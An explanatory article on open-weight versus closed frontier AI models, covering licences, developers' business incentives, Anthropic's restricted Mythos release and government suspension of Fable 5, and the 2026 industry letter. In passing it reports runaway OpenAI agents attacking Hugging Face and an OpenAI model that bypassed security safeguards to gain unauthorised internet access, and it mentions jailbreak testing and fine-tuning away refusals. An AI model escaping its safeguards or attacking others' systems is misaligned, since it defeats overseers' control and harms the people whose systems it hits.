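# Open-weight and closed frontier AI models: developers' incentives and the effect of shared infrastructure

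## What open-weight and closed mean, and who builds each

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a paid interface for other programs (an API). Most of the models covered here are large language models, which write text and code and increasingly work as agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on closed models, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their models' weights.

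Developers were sharing model weights before they began withholding them. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay from September 2026, traces the practice of sharing back to AlexNet, an image-recognition model whose makers distributed its weights in 2012. RedMonk is a software analyst firm whose clients include Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1 in 2018. It withheld those of GPT-2 in 2019, citing spam and offensive output, released them nine months later, and then kept GPT-3 closed in 2020. RedMonk attributes the wider move to closed models to commercial motives as well as caution, because a closed model is scarce and its developer can charge for that scarcity. Of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking in September 2026, 51% were open in some way.

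People disagree about whether developers should publish weights and whether doing so is profitable, and nearly everyone who offers figures has something at stake. Anthropic sells closed access, Nvidia sells chips, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, campaigns for openness.

### Weights, training and use

A language model is a long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights: software running on thousands of chips repeatedly feeds the model text, measures the error in its prediction of the next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The finished weights are stored in a file. Nobody can simply read facts or rules off it, but anyone with the file, some accompanying code and enough hardware can run the model.

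Running a model means giving it a prompt and computing the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This does not change the weights. Fine-tuning is further training, usually brief, that changes a finished model's weights to alter what it does. Developers fine-tune their own models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to adapt it to a new language or a company's own documents, or to make it stop refusing harmful requests.

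Open-weight models vary widely in the hardware they need. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger one needs a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip, according to ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025). Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October 2026, has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports. Only some are active because the model has a "mixture of experts" design, which uses 8 of 256 sub-networks in each specialised layer for a given token. The user must still store the whole model, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

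Meta tuned Muse Spark Open to run on a pair of Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, the file takes 816 gigabytes, which is too much for one machine but fits on two. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights and would need more than three times as much memory at the same precision, so hardly anyone could run it at home, even though anyone may download it.

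### What a holder of weights can do

An API customer sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer can see the traffic, block requests, and change or retire the model when it chooses. If it sells fine-tuning through its API, it keeps the fine-tuned weights too.

A company that has downloaded a model's weights can modify the model, build on it and run it on machines the company controls, so that its data never reach the developer. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that developers may modify the weights, run them on their own hardware and put them into commercial products, subject to an acceptable use policy. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro also lets people redistribute the model, with conditions for large companies, according to Metro Libre's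 *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

A 2026 incident shows why users might care who decides what a model refuses. Runaway OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, the main site from which people download open-weight models. Its staff asked closed frontier models to help with the defence, but the models refused because of safeguards built to stop attackers. Hugging Face instead used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as RedMonk recounts. Attackers can also use open-weight models to avoid such refusals.

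A developer also cannot recall a model that others have downloaded, whereas customers who use a model through an API lose it when the developer shuts the API down. Governments can still restrict the use of downloaded models. In late July 2026 the White House floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended restricting new deployments of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive applications unless independently evaluated safeguards were in place. According to Anews, Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence, told CNBC that customers wanted American open-weight models partly because they were unsure of continued access to foreign ones. Those customers risk losing permission to use foreign models and access to new versions, but the weights they already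 hold will keep working.

A buyer without a rack of suitable chips benefits less from open weights. They rent the model from a hosting company, which can see their traffic much as a closed developer would, but they can choose among hosts and switch without changing models. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open was available from seven API platforms at launch.

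### From API-only to fully open

Developers differ in how much of a model they release. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October 2026 as a closed model, available through its own services without downloadable weights. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro under a custom licence. OpenAI releases its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that requires little more than keeping the licence notice. Nvidia also publishes much, but not all, of the training data for its Nemotron models. Fully open models are released with their weights, training data and training code. One example is Olmo 3, a reasoning model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025. The examples from gpt-oss onwards come from *Open Language Models*, a 2026 Harvard lecture by Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo family and argues for more openness.

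The difference between open-weight and fully open matters most to people who want to know how a model was made. Researchers need the training data and code to repeat the training or test the effect of changing one part of it; with only the weights, they can study only the finished model. A 2025 report from the Linux Foundation, which houses many open-source software projects, likens published weights to compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies ship programs while keeping the source code private. The comparison is fair about how little the weights reveal of a model's origins, but misleading about how much control they give users, because fine-tuning a model is far easier than rewriting a binary.

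Companies and journalists often call any model with downloadable weights "open source". Amazon (2026) announced Ergo as "fully open-weights", which means that the weights are available, but not necessarily the data. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, objects in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that weights alone do not give people what they need to use, study, share and modify a system. Its newer Open Source AI Definition also covers data and code.

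In August 2026, Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition asks for (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). The definition asks for a recipe rather than the full datasets because, according to a Mozilla blog post, its drafters accepted that sharing whole datasets can be impractical and did not want to disqualify developers for that reason alone.

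The ten-point checklist that Mozilla prints beside the finding is the older definition for software, which has no clause on training data, so the finding and the checklist rest on different texts. The finding also depends on which releases count as notable. In the same report, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for publishing weights, data and training code together, so fully open models do exist, but they are not what most people mean by open AI. Fortune (2026) similarly notes, without giving a count, that most providers of open-weight models do not fully reveal their training data.

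### The layers a model depends on

A model's weights can't be used on their own. Several layers lie between the factory that makes a chip and the person who types a question, and different companies earn money at different layers. Meta's launch of Muse Spark Open, as Mint describes it, involved nearly all of them.

| Layer | What it does | Muse Spark Open as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Carry out the arithmetic of training and running | Nvidia and AMD graphics chips, Apple's M5 Ultra |
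| Training software | Lets engineers build, train and fine-tune models | PyTorch |
| Weights | Hold what the model learned | A file on Hugging Face and the large cloud platforms |
| Serving engine | Runs the model efficiently for many users | vLLM, SGLang and others |
| Hosting | Rents out a running model through an API | Together AI, Groq and others |
| Application | Gives the user something to work with | Coding and video-editing agents |

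OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights private and sell hosting and applications built on them. Customers can buy access to Claude only from Anthropic or a cloud company it has authorised.

Companies that specialize in open-weight models sell at the same two layers, but anyone else may host the same weights. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own API, and also offers a chat app and a coding tool. A rival host can charge less because it didn't pay for the training, which helps explain why Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell the model as a service and take in more than $20 million a year.

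Cloud companies can sell hosting for a model regardless of who made it. Amazon's platform Bedrock offered models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot before Ergo existed. Amazon also designs its own chips and runs Ergo on them, charging $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Ron Diamant, a vice-president in the chips division, was one of the executives who explained the release to reporters. He said that no American company of Amazon's reputation was providing an open-weight model, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). Alibaba and Google likewise use their models to bring business to their clouds.

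Nvidia sells hardware, and a popular free model gives people a reason to buy more of it. IBM sells consulting and software around its small Granite models. Meta's money comes from advertising in its applications, as does much of Google's. Ai2 and the Swiss consortium do not depend on sales.

### Who releases what

Few large developers have released only open-weight or only closed models. OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 openly but kept GPT-3 closed. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* places this change after Microsoft's first investment of $1 billion. OpenAI published no further open language model until it released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, the date of Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). All the releases OpenAI lists from late September to early November 2026 are closed products.

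Meta moved from open-weight to closed models and then partly back. Starting in 2023, it published the weights of its Llama models, but never those of Behemoth, the largest of the Llama 4 generation. In spring 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model and described it as "not suitable for open sourcing". Half a year later it released Muse Spark Open, built on a later version with extra safety training for use outside Meta's own services. Arab48 reports that Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through those services.

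Amazon also changed course, giving Ergo away at its annual conference in 2026. At the previous year's conference, Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business, had told analysts, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

Developers that announce a model may publish its weights the same day, months later or never. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically published weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often took a hundred days or more, if they published them at all. Moonshot followed the Chinese pattern with Kimi K3.1 Pro, releasing it through its API on 23 October 2026 and publishing the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November. The French company Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October, promised the weights by the end of the month and published them on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Amazon released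 Ergo's weights on the day it announced the model.

The table gives each developer's latest known practice as of early December 2026.

| Developer | Current practice | Earlier course | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed: Claude | No change | Lambert |
| OpenAI | Main GPT models closed; gpt-oss (2025) open-weight | GPT-2 open after a delay, GPT-3 closed | RedMonk |
| Google | Gemini closed; smaller Gemma models open-weight | Gemma 4 dropped the custom licence of Gemma 1 to 3 | Lambert |
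| Meta | Muse Spark Open open-weight; Muse Wonder closed | Llama open-weight, first Muse Spark closed | Arab48, RedMonk |
| Amazon | Ergo open-weight | Cloud chief spoke against giving models away in 2025 | Amazon, RedMonk |
| Nvidia | Nemotron open-weight, with much of the data | No change | Lambert |
| Mistral | Large 4 open-weight; hosts need a commercial licence | API preview came first | news.at |
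| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro open-weight, with a revenue-gated licence | Looser terms for K2 | Metro Libre, RedMonk |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8-Max: small version under Apache 2.0, largest under commercial restrictions | Model previously closed | RedMonk |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight, permissive licence | No change | Lambert |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 open-weight, with a condition for the very largest firms | GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence | Lambert |
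| Ai2 | Olmo 3 fully open | No change | Lambert |

Until the autumn of 2026, the strongest open-weight models were nearly all Chinese; RedMonk named only Nvidia's Nemotron and Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, as exceptions. Then, within seven weeks, Meta, Mistral and Amazon each released a model with roughly a trillion weights, and each claimed to rank first in some way among American or Western open-weight models. None clearly displaced the Chinese leader. In the comparison Amazon published with its model, Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best open-weight score on eight of the nine public benchmarks. Ergo leads on the ninth and on all three of Amazon's internal tests, whose tasks are private.

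## The case for keeping weights closed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep their strongest models closed. In late July 2026 OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic, signed an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that all three companies still depend on selling access to closed models. Signing the letter was reasonably consistent with that business, since a company can want others to be free to publish weights and still prefer to keep its own closed.

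### Repaying the cost of training

A developer pays for training before it sells anything, and pays for computing every time someone uses the model. Revenue above the computing cost goes towards the training bill, the staff and the next model. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and charges $10 per million output tokens, of which $4 covers computing. With the remaining $6, it would recover the training cost after selling about 167 trillion output tokens.

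If the developer publishes the weights, another company can rent similar chips, run the same model for the same $4 and make a profit selling at $5. The developer then has to cut its price to about $5 or lose its customers, and it now has to sell 1,000 trillion tokens to recover the cost of training. More hosts would push the price lower. These numbers are invented, but any developer that competes with hosts of its own model faces the same problem.

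Actual prices fit this argument less well. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Moonshot charges the same for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, helped by a licence that requires large hosts to make a separate agreement. The two companies' margins may still differ, because they depend on what each company spends on computing.

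The sums at stake are large, though the latest figures are unconfirmed. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). In late September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources for a figure near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters reported in August, from a single source, that Anthropic's figure was over $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Annualised revenue scales a recent period's income up to a full year, so a fast-growing company has taken in much less than that over the past twelve months.

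Investors are betting that the income from access fees will continue. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the largest public offering in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Google depends less on access fees because its advertising business can cover much of the cost of Gemini.

### What a developer can do with a hosted model

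Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an Anthropic post on 27 July 2026 that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them after release.

A developer that hosts its own model can see what people ask it to do. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, AI companies know from their usage data that people already try to use closed models for cyber and biological attacks. Keeping weights private evidently does not stop these attempts, but it gives the developer a chance to notice them and close the user's account.

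The developer can also screen requests before they reach the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, diverts or blocks sensitive requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). When someone finds a jailbreak (a way past the safeguards), the developer can update the screening for every user at once. Anthropic relies on such fixes because it suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

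### Project Glasswing

Anthropic made the fullest use of this control with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. When the company announced it in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities and offered it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. By June, about 200 organisations had access, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026).

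An intruder can exploit the same vulnerability that a program's owner can repair. Under the restricted release, members of the group could search their own systems for vulnerabilities, while outsiders could not buy the tool.

Anthropic then prepared a version for the public. In the weeks before its launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards very broadly. Anthropic also claimed that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier deployed model, but acknowledged that many users found them too broad.

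On 9 June Anthropic launched two products built on the same model. The public got Fable 5, with the screening in place. Glasswing members were to get Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic could not have done this with open weights. The screening runs on computers that Anthropic controls, so anyone who downloaded Fable 5 would have had the model underneath Mythos 5 without that screening. Anthropic could have trained refusals into the weights, but users can remove those by fine-tuning. Sending the weights only to the 200 organisations would also have been unsafe, because a thief could then have stolen them from any of the 200.

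It is harder to say how much harm Glasswing prevented. Anthropic counted the vulnerabilities itself, and finding a flaw does not fix it. Anthropic also chose the members, so volunteers outside the group who maintained widely used programs had no early access. The head start was probably short, because a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by The Decoder, found that open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier on cybersecurity.

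### Amodei's post of July 2026

Most of Amodei's post concerned national security. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, had approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of stealing research through distillation. The White House had also suggested banning Chinese models. The industry responded to the possible sanctions and ban with the open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them.

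His greater fear is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build models more powerful than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

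Amodei's lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights do add to these risks, wherever the model comes from.

He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither fear. The Chinese government would still have its models, and people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he says has never been his goal.

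Amodei proposes three measures instead:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. He reasons from scaling laws, the regular way in which models improve as developers use more computing. China makes few advanced chips, so he thinks it cannot overtake American models without American hardware.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, so in his view it lets Chinese labs partly evade the chip controls. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.
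- **Mandatory safety testing.** Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, would have them tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei says that China would have to take part for this to work, and thinks it might, because it too has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

He accepts much of the industry letter, including its claims that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives a counterexample from biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp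 Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. He wants testing to settle such questions.

Amodei's greater fear is a good reason for American companies to keep their best weights private, since publishing them would give every government in the world access. It is a weak reason to restrict anyone else's open models, and he does not use it to argue for that. He mainly proposes chip controls to address this fear. Critics cited by The Decoder reply that cutting off sales mostly speeds the growth of China's own chip industry. They also defend distillation as a legitimate and useful technique.

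The testing proposal formally treats open and closed models alike, but an open model would have more trouble passing. This is because a tester can give a closed developer credit for its screening and account bans, but has to assume that somebody will remove an open-weight model's refusals. Amodei allows that this could improve, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training that might make open-weight models safer.

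### Safety and self-interest

All of this suits Anthropic's business. Private weights protect its margin, chip controls hold back its cheapest competitors, and a rich company can afford compliance more easily than a start-up. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the strategy "regulatory capture". According to Fortune (2026), he accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would remove competition from start-ups and open-source models.

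Amodei can answer that he opposed a ban on Chinese models, the measure that would have protected American developers most directly. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge for another reason. He thinks industries capture regulators slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry, which weakens business influence. His argument is about whether capture would succeed, not about what Anthropic wants. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, which reports his view, adds that Amodei wants new rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier but has not said where the line falls. Open-weight developers therefore cannot tell whether the rules would apply to them.

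A better test is whether closed developers have accepted losses for the sake of caution. Anthropic gave up public sales of its most capable model by keeping it off general sale from April to June 2026, although the restricted release also brought the company a good deal of attention. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. However, the pause was a response to an incident, and the assessment of the harm is OpenAI's own.

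Anthropic's latest delay is stronger evidence because Amodei says no incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off its next model's pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives safety and security as the reasons. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 other employees, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It also set a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on making later models more capable. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time.

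The company's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but a broker also recommended them that day and they joined an MSCI index, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, thinks slowing down benefits the labs financially, because each new model costs more than the last and investors can more easily see a path to profit if spending eases.

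These cases make it hard to dismiss the companies' safety talk as a pretext, since both gave up time in a race they badly want to win. But their sacrifices came from slowing down or selling to fewer people, and neither company lost money in these cases by keeping its weights private. Separating the safety motive from the commercial one would require a developer that expected to earn more by publishing its weights and still refused on safety grounds, and neither company's record here includes such a case.

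### What customers lose

Provider control has drawbacks for customers even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 in its API on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice, and customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. The replacement OpenAI recommends for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for output, although TecAdmin points out that another new model, GPT-6 Luna, is cheaper than GPT-5 mini and may be good enough.

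The coding tool Cursor came close to losing OpenAI's models for a different reason. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end the supply contract, under a clause that let it cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a shutoff date of 12 November and said Cursor would get no future models in the meantime. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to keep to OpenAI's terms, partly because Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had broken them. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that the admission concerned distillation.

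Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could have kept access with their own OpenAI API keys or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

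Instead of cutting off access on 12 November, OpenAI extended it temporarily. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra, its more capable line. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal also strengthens protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the price, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The main harm to Cursor's users was therefore three months of uncertainty about what their tool would offer. A smaller company that relied on OpenAI for most of its traffic would have had much less bargaining power.

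Customers of Fable 5 had no such notice. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Open Fable 5 sessions ended in errors, API requests failed, and new sessions went to the user's default model or the older Opus 4.8. Members of Glasswing, a programme meant to help defenders, also lost access to Mythos 5.

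Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a jailbreak. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders must rely mainly on Anthropic's account. The suspension had apparently ended by late July, when The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* said Fable 5 was probably the model whose guardrails had blocked Hugging Face's staff as they responded to the attack by OpenAI's agents.

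Anthropic protested that if the government recalled models over such narrow findings, it could halt every new release in the industry. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, argues that the company was making the open letter's case for itself. The parallel is only partial, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling access, while the signatories were defending the right to publish weights. But the order could take effect within hours only because one company held the weights, and Anthropic's safety case rests partly on its ability to withdraw models. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, said that the suspension had affected customers in Britain as well as the United States. He raised the issue of technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

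## Why some companies give weights away

Open weights appeal to customers who have lost a closed model overnight. The benefit is less obvious for a company that pays to train a model and then lets its competitors download it. Non-profit and public developers have their own reasons for releasing weights, but most large open-weight models come from companies that expect to make money.

### Selling something else

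The programmer Joel Spolsky's *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) addresses a similar question about free software, which is why companies with shareholders were paying large teams to write programs that anyone could copy. It explains that these companies sold complements of the programs. A complement is a product that people usually buy together with another, as they buy petrol for a car. When one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. A company therefore gains if its complements become commodities, which are interchangeable products that many suppliers sell for little more than cost. IBM, for example, was paying for open-source business software while it built up a consulting division.

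The most obvious complement of a model is the computing needed to run it. Suppose a hospital spends $100,000 a month on a closed model that costs $10 per million tokens, of which $4 covers computing. It gets 10 billion tokens, and $40,000 goes to computing. If hosts sell an equally good open-weight model for $5, the same budget buys 20 billion tokens and $80,000 goes to computing, while the closed developer loses the $60,000 it used to keep. These figures are invented, and spending on computing doubles only if the hospital can use twice as many tokens. If it needs only 10 billion, it saves $50,000 and the chipmaker gains nothing.

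Nvidia is well placed to profit from cheap models because it sells chips to open developers, closed developers and hosting companies. But a free model also helps rival chipmakers. Amazon runs Ergo on its own chips, and Muse Spark Open runs on AMD and Apple hardware. Spolsky mocked Sun Microsystems for promoting Java, which let programs run on any company's computers and so made Sun's own easier to replace. Nvidia profits from its free models only while most people prefer to run them on Nvidia chips.

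Spolsky also doubted that hardware companies could turn software into a commodity, because people get used to one program and dislike switching. This applies less to language models, because an API customer sends text and gets text back, so changing models is easier than changing office software. Prompts written for one model may still work less well with another.

Cloud companies gain from any popular model they can host. To sell access to someone else's closed model, they have to agree terms with its developer, but they can host a model with a permissive licence without paying anyone for it. Amazon can profit from Ergo through both its cloud and its chips.

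Meta's reasons for giving weights away are less clear. It earned $59.36 billion from advertising in one quarter, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, so it does not need to charge for its models. It does need a good model for the assistant it is building into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, writes that the Llama models gave Meta influence over the AI industry while rivals earned more from access fees. Outside developers who build tools around Meta's models save it some work and make it less dependent on competitors. But free weights do not obviously make people spend more time on Instagram. Meta can afford to give weights away because of its advertising revenue, but it does not have a very strong reason to do so, which may be why it keeps changing its policy.

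### Getting noticed

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had few customers outside China when they began publishing weights. A German bank is unlikely to send its records to an unfamiliar company's servers in China, but its engineers might download the model and test it on the bank's own machines. Some will then recommend it, write tools for it or pay for the developer's other services. Publishing weights also lets engineers examine the work of a company they might join, which presumably helps with recruitment, though the effect is hard to measure.

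Chinese developers are also short of chips. An analyst quoted by Scientific American says the shortage makes open weights more attractive to them, though it does not fully explain their strategy. Once the weights are public, platforms such as Databricks can run the model on computing capacity they have already paid for. The developer reaches people it could not have served itself, but it earns nothing from them unless its licence requires the hosts to pay.

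Moonshot tried to get both early sales and wider reach with Kimi K3. Interconnected reports that the company sold the model only through its own platform from 16 July 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, so customers had to buy from it for the first eleven days, when curiosity was probably highest.

Alibaba needs the publicity less. It already has a large cloud business to find customers for, and it has not released the weights of every model. BestHub lists Qwen 3.6-Plus as available only through an API.

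### Undercutting the leaders

A company with few customers loses little when prices fall. Suppose the market leader earns $10 billion a year from access fees after computing costs, and a follower earns $200 million. If the follower publishes the weights of a good model and both companies' incomes halve, the follower loses $100 million a year and the leader loses $5 billion, money it might have spent on its next model.

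A company that publishes weights to hurt a leading rival still needs to gain something from the rival's loss, such as customers or time to catch up. Every other company behind the leader gets the same help without paying to train a model. So hurting a rival is more likely to be a welcome side effect of publishing weights than a sufficient reason for it.

Zuckerberg has been open about wanting to attack rivals' margins. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 at a low price, he said that other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins." *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can afford a price war because of its advertising income. But Muse Spark 1.1 was closed, which shows that a company can start a price war without releasing weights. It can also end the war by raising its price again, which would be much harder once other hosts had the weights. OpenAI was also not easy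 to undercut, since its comparably capable GPT-5.6 Luna cost less to run than Meta's model.

### The industry letter

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) argues from the public interest. Jensen Huang drew attention to it with his first post on X (Fortune, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Microsoft did much of the organising.

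Nvidia and the other signatories begin their case with access. They argue that few organisations can train an advanced model, but many could adapt one. A start-up or university could run a small, cheap model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for difficult problems. Competition among hosts, chipmakers and application companies would bring prices down. Customers would also keep control of their data and of whatever they had trained into the model, even if a supplier changed its terms.

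On security, the signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. Two events in 2026 support their argument: closed models refused to help Hugging Face during an attack, and a single government order cut off all of Fable 5's customers within hours.

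The letter's requests are fairly modest. The signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also want it to treat ordinary distillation differently from unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models.

The comparison with open-source software is the weakest part of the argument. When outsiders find a flaw in a program, the people at risk can install the repaired version. But if a model is found to help attackers, a safer version protects people only if the attackers install it, which they have no reason to do. Wide scrutiny can still improve later models and warn defenders, but it protects people less reliably than it does with software.

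The 25 organisations that signed first sell very different things.

| What they mainly sell or do | First signatories | How they benefit from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and computers | Nvidia, Dell | People need hardware to run the models |
| Cloud services, business software and consulting | Microsoft, IBM, Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Their products can include cheaper AI |
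| AI search and coding tools | Perplexity, Replit | They depend less on closed suppliers |
| Advertising | Meta | Outsiders build on its models |
| Models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Reflection | They remain free to release their own |
| Sharing and comparing models | Hugging Face, Arena | They have more models to offer |
| Investment in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Their companies have lower costs |
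| Minerals | Mariana Minerals | It can use cheaper AI |
| Advocacy and shared software | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla | Openness is part of their mission |

Most of these organisations would use, host or invest in open-weight models that someone else had paid to train. Their signatures are therefore good evidence of demand for free models, but much weaker evidence that anyone will keep supplying them.

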